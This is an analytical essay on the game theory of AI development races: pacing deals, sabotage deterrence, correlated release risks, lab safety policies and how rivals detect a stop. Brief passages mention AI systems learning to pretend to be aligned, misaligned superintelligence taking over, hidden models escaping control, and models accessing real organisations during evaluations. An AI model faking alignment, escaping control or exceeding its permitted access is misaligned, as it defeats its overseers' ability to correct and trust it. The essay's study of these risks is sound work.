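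Raising the stakes can make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the bargain would fail at every gap, because the leader would have too little reason to buy off its rival. The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. When it is low, a distant laggard may drop out without any deal, but when it is very high, both states keep researching at any distance and no bargain can stop them.

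Cash is often less effective than shared knowledge at persuading a laggard to pause its research. A laggard that received a single payment could take the money and resume its research. If the payments were regular, the leader would keep pulling ahead and might stop paying once the laggard could no longer threaten it. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

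In some cases, the bargain holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research in secret. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are likely enough to expose the secret research.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The effect of technical help is less clear. Some studies find that countries which receive it are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

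The comparison with the treaty is weakest on the final prize, because the treaty's nuclear powers already had their weapons, while an AI laggard would have to give up a race that nobody had yet won. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the worked example, the laggard accepts such a deal because it knows it is two discoveries behind and would probably lose anyway. It would refuse if it thought it was only one discovery behind.

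### Sabotage, decisive weapons and pre-emptive strikes

A state that is losing a race can also try to slow the leader down. Root's games between the United States and China center on this choice. In the opening game, the two countries sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse.

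The effect of repetition is surprising, since repetition usually makes cooperation easier. In an invented example, each country gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a grim trigger, under which any sabotage ends cooperation permanently, cooperation is very stable, because a saboteur gains 1 now and loses a discounted total of 18 later.

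Now suppose that in each round there is some chance that one country obtains a decisive weapon, which ends the game. The weapon adds 20 to its owner's payoff and subtracts 20 from the other country's. If only one country sabotaged its rival in that round, that country gets the weapon. Otherwise each country is equally likely to get it.

Repeated play helps only if the game is likely to last long enough for a country to punish its rival's sabotage. At a 10% chance per round, a lone saboteur gains 3 and loses about 8.5 later, so cooperation survives. At 50%, it gains 11 and loses only 1.6, because the game will probably end before its rival can retaliate. Cooperation breaks down at about 20%, but the threshold would rise to about 35% if the weapon were worth 5 to its owner and lowered the other country's payoff by 5.

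RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Moon (2026), reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two states choose in each period to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, the threat of later punishment deters them less. Sytsma and Moon recommend preparing measures that would tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand.

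Only shared dangers make cooperation possible in Root's games. In the invented example, if the chance of a decisive weapon is 50%, cooperation becomes stable when each country suffers an expected harm of at least 5.2 in any round in which either commits sabotage. A 5% chance of a disaster that harms each country by 104 would be enough. The threshold is high because the shared danger has to outweigh a prize that only one country can win.

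Sytsma and Moon make a similar distinction. Fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but deterring a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first also requires a good chance of catching it.

#### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the threat of sabotage could create stability. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. If the threat works, no state makes such a bid and no sabotage takes place. In Root's opening game, by contrast, the countries do sabotage each other.

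The payoffs in *Safety Not Guaranteed* help to show when a laggard would carry out such a threat. If the leader's system has a probability q of causing a disaster and otherwise wins the race, letting it go ahead costs the laggard

q + (1 − q)e.

At a 10% risk of disaster, an attack certain to stop the rival is worth at most 0.37 of the cost of a shared disaster when enmity is 0.3, and 0.91 when enmity is 0.9. An attack that works half the time is worth at most half as much, or about 0.19 and 0.46. A hostile state would therefore risk a much more serious war to stop its rival. For a state with little enmity, most of the reason to attack must come from the danger of the system itself.

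IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two reasons why doing nothing might be very harmful. A small lead could quickly grow into unrivalled dominance once AI automates its own research, and a misaligned superintelligence might take over.

The attack must also be likely to work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of the other's domestic AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. If a country could reach superintelligence before the attack came, it could also prevent the attack, so the threat would give the leading country a reason to hurry.

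These objections are strong against large-scale attacks but weaker against quieter sabotage that takes little to attempt. Such sabotage may only delay the leader, though, and is likely to increase enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, higher enmity can raise the risk of disaster and never lowers it.

### Is restraint rational for both countries?

In contrast to Root's opening game, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

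"Rational for each" could mean that a country should hold back whatever its rival does, or only if its rival also holds back. Martin and Kelly's interest in verification fits the second meaning better, because a country with reason to hold back in any case would have much less need to check on its rival.

Even the weaker claim depends on the model's assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes its model as mathematically neutral, but the model assumes that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The countries choose only whether to accelerate, so the model can't show whether they would agree not to build AGI at all.

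A laggard has less reason to refrain than a leader, because a freeze would preserve the existing lead. In the LessWrong post's calculation, where mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, two equal countries could both refrain at any risk above 10% if doom was nine times as bad as winning was good. But if winning is worth 1 and the lead is worth 0.5 to the leader and −0.5 to the laggard, the leader would refrain at any risk above 5%, and the laggard only above 15%. Between 5% and 15%, restraint is rational only for the leader.

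A transfer can close part of this gap. At a 12% risk, the laggard would refrain from building if the leader gave up 0.3 of its advantage, and the leader would still prefer restraint. Below 10%, no transfer works, because any division that satisfies one country gives the other a reason to build.

Salib recommends that the United States also be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In the calculation, a credible threat of a 0.3 penalty for building superintelligence would have the same effect on a laggard as a gift of 0.3. The leader would give up less by making the threat than by giving the gift if it never had to carry out the threat. But a threat may also make the laggard more hostile, and a laggard that expected to win might not believe the leader could punish it afterwards.

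Actual diplomacy has not gone nearly as far as any of these bargains. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. As War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out, these measures include no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI development. They could still help if each country already preferred restraint and only doubted the other's intentions, but talking won't be enough if the laggard would rather build regardless of what the leader does.

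## Does each additional release add to the danger?

In the two-lab example, a second release adds nothing to the danger. If each release carried its own risk, a lab might do better to hold back even if its rival released. Much of the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about whether additional releases add risk.

### Two versions of one game

Conitzer took up the question after an AI safety event in October 2026, where some people described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and others objected. In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, which corresponds to release here. A player who starts it gains a private benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up when both start, player A's payoffs are as follows.

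| | B releases | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A holds | −r | 0 |

A gains 1 − r by releasing, whatever B does, so A only needs to know whether r is above 1 to decide. Conitzer works through three values of r.

| r | Both release | A releases alone | A holds alone | Neither releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

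Suppose a release brings a benefit of 1 to the player who makes it and an equal loss to both players. If that loss is 1/4, both players release and both are better off for it. If it is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains a net 1/4 from its own release and loses 3/4 from the other's. If it is 3/2, a release harms even the player who makes it, so neither player releases, whatever it expects the other to do.

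Conitzer then takes the opposite extreme. Suppose recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster, whoever starts it, or never does. Nobody knows which, but a second attempt adds no risk. At r = 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B releases | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now both players holding is an equilibrium, and so is both releasing. This is a stag hunt, whereas the same damage gave each player a single best choice, whatever the other did, when risks added up. The prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4 also disappears, because two players who both release get 1/4 each, which is more than the 0 they get if both hold.

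### Between the extremes

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies in between. To cover that case, suppose a second release adds a share k of the first one's damage, so that two releases do damage of (1 + k)r. If B holds, A gains by releasing when r is below 1. If B releases, A's release adds only kr, so A gains by releasing when r is below 1/k. Both players prefer mutual release to mutual holding when r is below 1/(1 + k). These three cutoffs divide the values of r into four ranges, each of which gives a different game.

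| Game | Condition | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release is good for both | r < 1/(1 + k) | below 1 | below 0.83 | below 0.67 | below 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/(1 + k) < r < 1 | never | 0.83 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1 < r < 1/k | above 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 | never |
| Holding is best whatever the rival does | r > 1/k | never | above 5 | above 2 | above 1 |

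Conitzer sets a player's payoff from the rival's success to zero and remarks that another number would not affect the argument. A different number would not change either player's best choice, but it can change whether they regret the result. In the two-lab example, everything a lab gains by releasing comes from its rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at low hazards even though k is 0.

If the two labs' accidents were independent, they would keep control after a joint release with probability (1 − p)². Suppose again that both will hold in later rounds. At a hazard of 10%, a lab whose rival releases gets 1 + 9 × 0.81 = 8.29 by releasing too, and 8.60 by holding. It should hold in either case. The stag hunt, which covered every hazard above 5.6% when the risk was common, shrinks to a narrow band between 5.6% and 5.9%. (It returns above 94%, where the first release has almost certainly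 ended everything already.)

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* changes in the same way. In it, only the winner's system can cause doom. The post's author acknowledges in the comments that if a loser's misaligned system could too, mutual restraint could become the only equilibrium at high risks. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the systems fail independently, and a misaligned system is equally deadly whether it wins or loses, the game is a stag hunt only when the risk is between 10% and about 11%. Above that, each side should refrain even if the other builds. If a misaligned loser caused doom only half the time, the upper limit would be about 22%.

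### How players drift into the bad equilibrium

Conitzer finds the stag hunt an odd story for this game because he sees leaving the button alone as the natural default. He replaces the hunters with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. If the house is flammable, a candle in either apartment will burn down the whole building. A tenant living there alone would never take the risk, but one whose neighbour already lights candles gains no safety by not lighting them.

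Conitzer's best explanation for how the tenants could end up like this is habit. They used to light tiny, harmless candles. Then the shops had only large ones, but each tenant still expected the other to light them. When AI systems were weaker, developers may likewise have grown used to everyone pushing ahead.

This kind of drift requires a largely common risk. Suppose r rises slowly from a low level at which everybody rightly releases. With k at 1, releasing stops being worthwhile as soon as r passes 1. With k at 0.2, mutual release remains an equilibrium until r reaches 5, by which time each player is losing 5 in expectation from releases that once benefited both. The players can escape if their expectations change, even if their incentives don't, and Conitzer thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer course. He also worries that the story makes the risks of recursive self-improvement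 sound better understood than they are.

### "They will do it anyway"

The tenant's excuse is a common argument for going ahead with AI. It assumes that the rival is certain to release and that one's own release adds no risk. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will release with probability z. The expected damage from the lab's own release is then r(1 − z + kz), and releasing is worthwhile only if that is less than 1. The table shows the highest r at which releasing is worthwhile.

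| Chance that the rival releases | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 | 1 |

The size of the danger is irrelevant to the lab's decision only when the rival is certain to release and k is 0, the case Tan's cancellation argument covers. When the stakes are high, even a small doubt that the rival will release matters. If losing control would be 10,000 times as bad as a release is good, and the risk is 10%, r is 1,000. Even if the risk is wholly common (k = 0), the lab should hold unless it is more than 99.9% sure that its rival will release.

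People often infer this certainty from how fast rivals are moving. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on Katja Grace's blog, objects that many people may be building AI quickly even if speed isn't in their selfish interest. If they are racing by mistake or out of habit, someone might still persuade them to stop.

If a lab releases a year before its rival would have, the danger arrives a year sooner and safety researchers have one less year to work. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, only the frontier creates risk, so the leader can't blame a follower for the danger until the follower catches up.

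The argument is stronger against a rival that will release in every future round. In the two-lab example with independent 10% risks, a lab facing such a rival gets 3.69 by releasing every time and 2.63 by always holding. Its own releases do add to the danger, but the rival's releases already shorten its expected future so much that it loses less from the extra risk than it would from giving up the income from releasing. Both labs releasing forever is therefore an equilibrium even when risks are independent.

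#### The argument in company policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July allows the company to justify going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the first premise. If the analysis plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This exception makes sense because a developer with a clear lead can't argue that the danger is coming anyway.

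OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires more certainty. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable protection, and its own safeguards must remain stronger than that developer's. This second condition suits misuse, because an attacker who can use a badly protected system gains little from a better protected one. It does much less to limit the danger that OpenAI's own system escapes control.

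In the models, a lab knows k, but in practice it has to estimate k itself and has a commercial interest in a low estimate. Williams and Freund make a similar point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) about the policy's earlier pause commitment, which had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. They argue that keeping the commitment and invoking the clause would have encouraged the company to call the added risk small even when it wasn't.

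### Shared flaws and separate accidents

Releases share the risk to the extent that their developers rely on the same methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if, for example, systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning rather than experiment, and call them exploratory.

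In the 80,000 Hours interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute describes the leading companies' plans as broadly similar. They all combine character training, AI-assisted supervision and monitoring, although the companies use quite different techniques for character training and safeguards. Irving's main worry, which would apply to every company at once, is that all their evidence comes from systems still below human level in important respects and may not carry over to systems above it.

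Other dangers arise separately at each developer. A thief may steal a company's model, a malicious employee may tamper with it, or an engineer may misconfigure the environment meant to contain it. Each additional developer adds another chance of such an incident.

Tests of current systems suggest that failures of different companies' models are far from independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. The versions' failures overlapped substantially. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar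 architectures, training data and training methods among the likely reasons.

The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If the same holds for loss of control, k will fall as capability rises. At r = 3, a fall in k from 0.5 to 0.2 would change the game from one in which each lab holds whatever the others do to a stag hunt.

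Researchers could estimate k more directly by putting two labs' systems through the same safety tests. Suppose each system fails 10% of them. If the failures are independent, at least one system fails in 19% of the tests, so the second system adds nine percentage points and k is 0.9. If both fail together in 8%, at least one fails in 12%, and k is 0.2. But the tests would have to resemble the disaster being modeled, and wrong answers or bad trades are weak evidence about loss of control.

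Even a flaw shared by every lab doesn't make k zero unless it always leads to disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every lab's method is flawed, and that a flawed system causes a loss of control one time in five. The first release carries a 10% risk and the second adds 8%, so k is 0.8. Recent incidents look more like this case than like Conitzer's extreme. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents involving their advanced models. At Anthropic and Meta, models accessed real organisations during evaluations. The labs may well share a weakness, but the incidents were separate, and there would probably have been more of them if more labs had run such evaluations.

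A safe release is also less reassuring if a flawed method causes disaster only some of the time. If a flawed method always caused disaster, one safe release would show that the method was sound at that level of capability, and other labs could follow without risk. If a flawed method causes disaster one time in five, a safe release lowers the chance that the method is flawed only from 50% to 44%.

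### Many developers

The distinction matters more as the number of developers grows. In every column below, a single release carries a 10% risk.

| Developers that release | Wholly common risk | Mostly common (k = 0.2 for two) | Shared flaw that strikes one time in five | Independent accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 34% | 41% |
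| 10 | 10% | 26% | 45% | 65% |

Having fewer developers therefore makes the world much safer if accidents are independent, but no safer if the risk is entirely shared and at least one developer still releases. More developers also widen the range of r over which Conitzer's game is a prisoner's dilemma, unless k is 0. If every release after the first adds a fifth of the first one's damage, the dilemma begins at r = 0.83 with two developers and at r = 0.36 with ten.

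When the risk is wholly common, holding back avoids it only if every lab holds. At r = 3/2, a lab with one rival should hold if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to do the same. A lab with nine rivals needs to be about 96% confident that each of them will hold, if they decide independently. If all ten release systems with the same fatal flaw, a marginal risk analysis would correctly show that no single lab's release added any risk, so someone has to assess the releases together.

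Irving thinks that agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and political leaders, could slow development, but says lab heads want to act only jointly. That preference is easy to defend if the labs all share the same risk, because one lab's restraint then achieves nothing while the others release. But if ten labs each run an independent 10% risk, one lab's withdrawal lowers the total risk from 65% to 61% even if the other nine still release.

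## Can developers see and trust that a rival has stopped?

Company heads who will slow down only if their rivals do need a way to tell whether those rivals have slowed down. The threats considered so far work because when one lab releases while the others hold back, the others respond in the next round. A real lab may take much longer to notice a rival's release, and until it does, the rival keeps the full advantage of releasing alone.

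In the two-lab example, suppose both labs follow the grim trigger, but A can release alone n times before B responds. (B must also fail to guess the reason from the fall in its own income.) With x = 0.9 × (1 − p), breaking ranks is worth

1.5 × (1 + x + … + x^(n−1)) + x^n + x^(n+1) + … = (1.5 − 0.5x^n)/(1 − x).

At a hazard of 2%, this comes to 8.97 if B responds after one release, 9.80 after three and 10.15 after four. Holding is worth 10, so it is still the better choice if B responds after three releases, but not if B responds after four.

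| Hazard | Most unanswered releases that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 2% | 3 |
| 3% | 5 |
| 4% | 8 |
| 5% | 14 |
| Above 5.6% | Any number |

Slow detection does most damage when the danger is modest. Above 5.6%, as before, a lab would hold even if its rival never responded.

### When each firm can see the other stop

The labs in this example start out holding and need to notice a release, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* are already racing and need to notice a stop. Each firm advances at the same constant speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the frontier, never falls as it advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

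Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Then neither will race beyond a certain ceiling. If two firms are tied and one stops, the other will race on while its rival stands still, as long as its profit grows proportionally faster than the hazard rate. The ceiling is the first level of technology at which racing on is no longer worthwhile.

The proof works backwards from the ceiling. A firm that arrives there after its rival has stopped will stop too. If both firms arrive still racing, either can get both to stop by stopping first, because the other will see this and follow at once. A firm that races on can do no better than it would against a rival that stood still, and at the ceiling even that is worse than stopping. So both stop, without any promise or threat. The argument extends to more than two firms.

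In the model, the race also continues at least to the point where a lone firm would stop. The last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a lone firm, because a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress proportionally less valuable.

One of the paper's examples shows how far apart these points can be. Two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own progress increases the prize at a rate of 0.3 and also wins it a larger share, which adds another 0.5 when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 per unit of technology. Solving the example gives these results:

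| | Technology at the stop | Hazard at that point | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that could bind themselves to stop together | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

If the firms can see each other clearly, the race does end, but possibly at a point they would probably not survive to reach. With these numbers, the paper's equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first also ends at the ceiling. Both firms would prefer to stop together at 1.01, where the hazard equals the growth in profit from advancing side by side. But if one stopped there, the other would keep going to gain a lasting lead, and the firm that stopped could not start again to punish it.

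Whether a stop is permanent therefore matters. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of a renewed race might support an earlier stop, but such threats might also sustain racing beyond the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the hazard instead stayed at the level the frontier had reached, stopping would only prevent it from rising further. A hazard that was severe but the same at every frontier level would then never stop the race. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level would prolong the race, because the firms would have less future to protect.

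### When the news arrives late

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing knows little about whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. A firm that stops first loses some profit to its rival during this delay, and the hazard continues.

In the paper's example, the hazard is a constant 1, so the average wait for a disaster is one unit of time while the race continues. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α = 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β = 0.25, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. The hazard exceeds α, so with instant detection both firms would stop immediately. In multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, an immediate joint stop is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.74.

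Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average detection lag is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the hazard. In the example this is 15, so the lag would have to be fifteen times the average wait for a disaster. Even a one-in-sixteen chance that the rival notices in time is enough to make stopping worthwhile, because a safe future is worth over eight times as much as a race. Less patient firms need much quicker news. With a discount rate of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 to 1.5. Beyond the limit, equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, but nothing guarantees that the firms will find one.

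With a shorter lag, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second. The second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, and so ends up permanently ahead. If the average lag is 1, stopping first is worth 4.7 to a firm. If its rival has already stopped, racing on until it finds out is worth 6.9. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in.

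Faster detection reduces what a firm gains by holding out. At an average lag of 0.1, the two values are 8.9 and 9.5. The harm to each firm if both keep racing does not shrink, so neither can gain by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once detection is fast enough, the frontier overshoots the ceiling by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

### When a rival might never stop

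These results assume that each firm knows the other will stop when stopping is in its interest. The paper then drops this assumption and lets each firm be either rational or "crazy", in which case it never stops. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary would also never stop.

With the same numbers and an average lag of 2, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. If they put the chance below about 9%, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms can both stop immediately if each expects the other to, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above 17%, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever, as long as a rational rival would follow once it learned of the stop.

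Even in this high-trust zone, two rational firms may still race forever, because each may hope that the other will stop first. At a lag of 2, the paper puts the probability of this at no more than 71% if each firm believes its rival has a 20% chance of being rational, and no more than 4% if each believes the chance is 50%.

At some low levels of trust, improving monitoring initially destroys the equilibrium in which rational firms stop early. The table shows what a firm can expect from four plans when each firm gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational.

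| Average lag | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Race until news arrives that the rival stopped now | Stop first, if a rational rival follows on hearing of it | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a lag of 4, two rational firms can stop at an agreed moment, because each would lose more than it gained by waiting for confirmation. At a lag of 1, confirmation comes soon enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it arrives. If both wait, neither stops and confirmation never comes. Neither firm gains by stopping first, so both race until disaster. At a lag of 0.5, a rational rival would follow quickly enough to make stopping first better than racing forever.

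The agreed stop breaks down once the average lag falls below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Even then, the improvement may be small, because at a lag of 0.5 the paper's limit still allows a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever.

In the example, this setback occurs only if each firm gives its rival roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed stop breaks down. With a chance below about 5%, no firm ever stops, even if detection is instant. These percentages are low because the firms are patient and place a very high value on a safe future. They are therefore a poor guide to how much trust real developers need, but the more general lesson is that fast monitoring cannot entirely replace trust.

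Permanent stops also make trust harder to build. In the two-lab example, a lab could hold for one round and change course if its rival released, so it gave up only 0.5 in payoff to test the rival. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* can't run this test because it can't rejoin the race after stopping. Real pauses are usually reversible, which should make it easier for a developer to pause first.

### Progress that stays hidden until deployment

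In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and the threat of a race can keep both at the safety threshold. In an extension of that model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system stays hidden for a fixed lag L, until the firm releases it. Only released systems earn profit or create risk.

A firm can then race in secret for a time L while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety research. The rival can start racing too, but it can't catch up because both firms have the same maximum speed.

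With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, breaking away in secret is worth

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. This value rises with the lag. The critical lag L* is the one at which it equals the value of pacing.

The earlier pacing example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with ten years as the unit of time. At a hazard of 9% a year, secret racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never does, compared with 0.400 for pacing. The two are equal at a lag of about six years. Other hazards give these critical lags:

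| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The 5% limit is the same as in the original model. At 10% or more, a firm gains nothing by breaking away, even if its rival never responds. Between 5% and 10%, a lag of several months matters mainly near 5%, where firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

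The assumption that hidden systems have no effect until deployment is doubtful. A company can use them to speed up its own research, which would make its hidden lead grow faster than in the model. They can also escape control before anyone outside the company knows they exist. If hidden systems created risk from the start, racing in secret would be less attractive, because the danger would come before the profits.

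Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems, could work inside a company and track its research. A firm that agreed to this could no longer race in secret, but its rival would have less reason to suspect it of doing so.

### When revealing strength makes a race safer

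Publishing capabilities can also make a race more dangerous, though in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues this happens only when small leads are nearly decisive. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0 the race is a coin flip, and as m grows without limit, the stronger performer always wins.

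In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is then safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. At m = 6, a state that took half the possible precautions would have a 95% chance of beating an equally capable rival that took all of them. If the state took 90% of the precautions, its chance would be 65%.

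When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. As luck matters more, the leader gains less from cutting corners, so both it and its rival become more careful. The danger when capabilities are private comes mainly from weak states, which can't tell whether their rival is also weak. Their behaviour changes more slowly as luck matters more, so once luck matters enough, public capabilities are safer.

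Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and revealed that it was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not prioritised speed, sped up the American programme, and the United States launched a satellite four months later.

The race for long-range missiles went differently because the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal without proving its claims. The US Air Force believed the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own forces. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information about the numbers might have prevented some of the build-up.

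These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and not all of them fit well. The paper presents South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race in which secrecy kept the risk low. But it also says that South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were, which suggests the race was not close. The missile case is more relevant to AI because a developer can easily exaggerate or conceal what an unreleased system can do.

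These results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because of what players learn and when they can act. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their precautions once, so information can only change their view of how close the race is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. An inspector could give those firms much of what they need by reporting only whether a developer had stopped or stayed within an agreed limit. The report wouldn't have to reveal who was ahead, so it should lead to less of the corner-cutting seen in close races.

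### What outsiders could see in late 2026

Rivals can easily observe a release, but they can infer less and less from it about what a company has built. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a November report by the news site Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders get some hints, as when an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But they can learn little from a result like that about how quickly a company is advancing or what it will train next.

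The gap could also become permanent. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), which covers the same Axios report, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Neither company has announced plans to do so. If they kept those models internal, a rival that judged their progress by their releases might never learn that they had broken an agreement to pace.

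Testing before release has shortened the lag only slightly. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had with several models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days to assess versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. The testers had no duty to tell rivals anything, and even immediate full disclosure would have given rivals at most a couple of weeks' notice.

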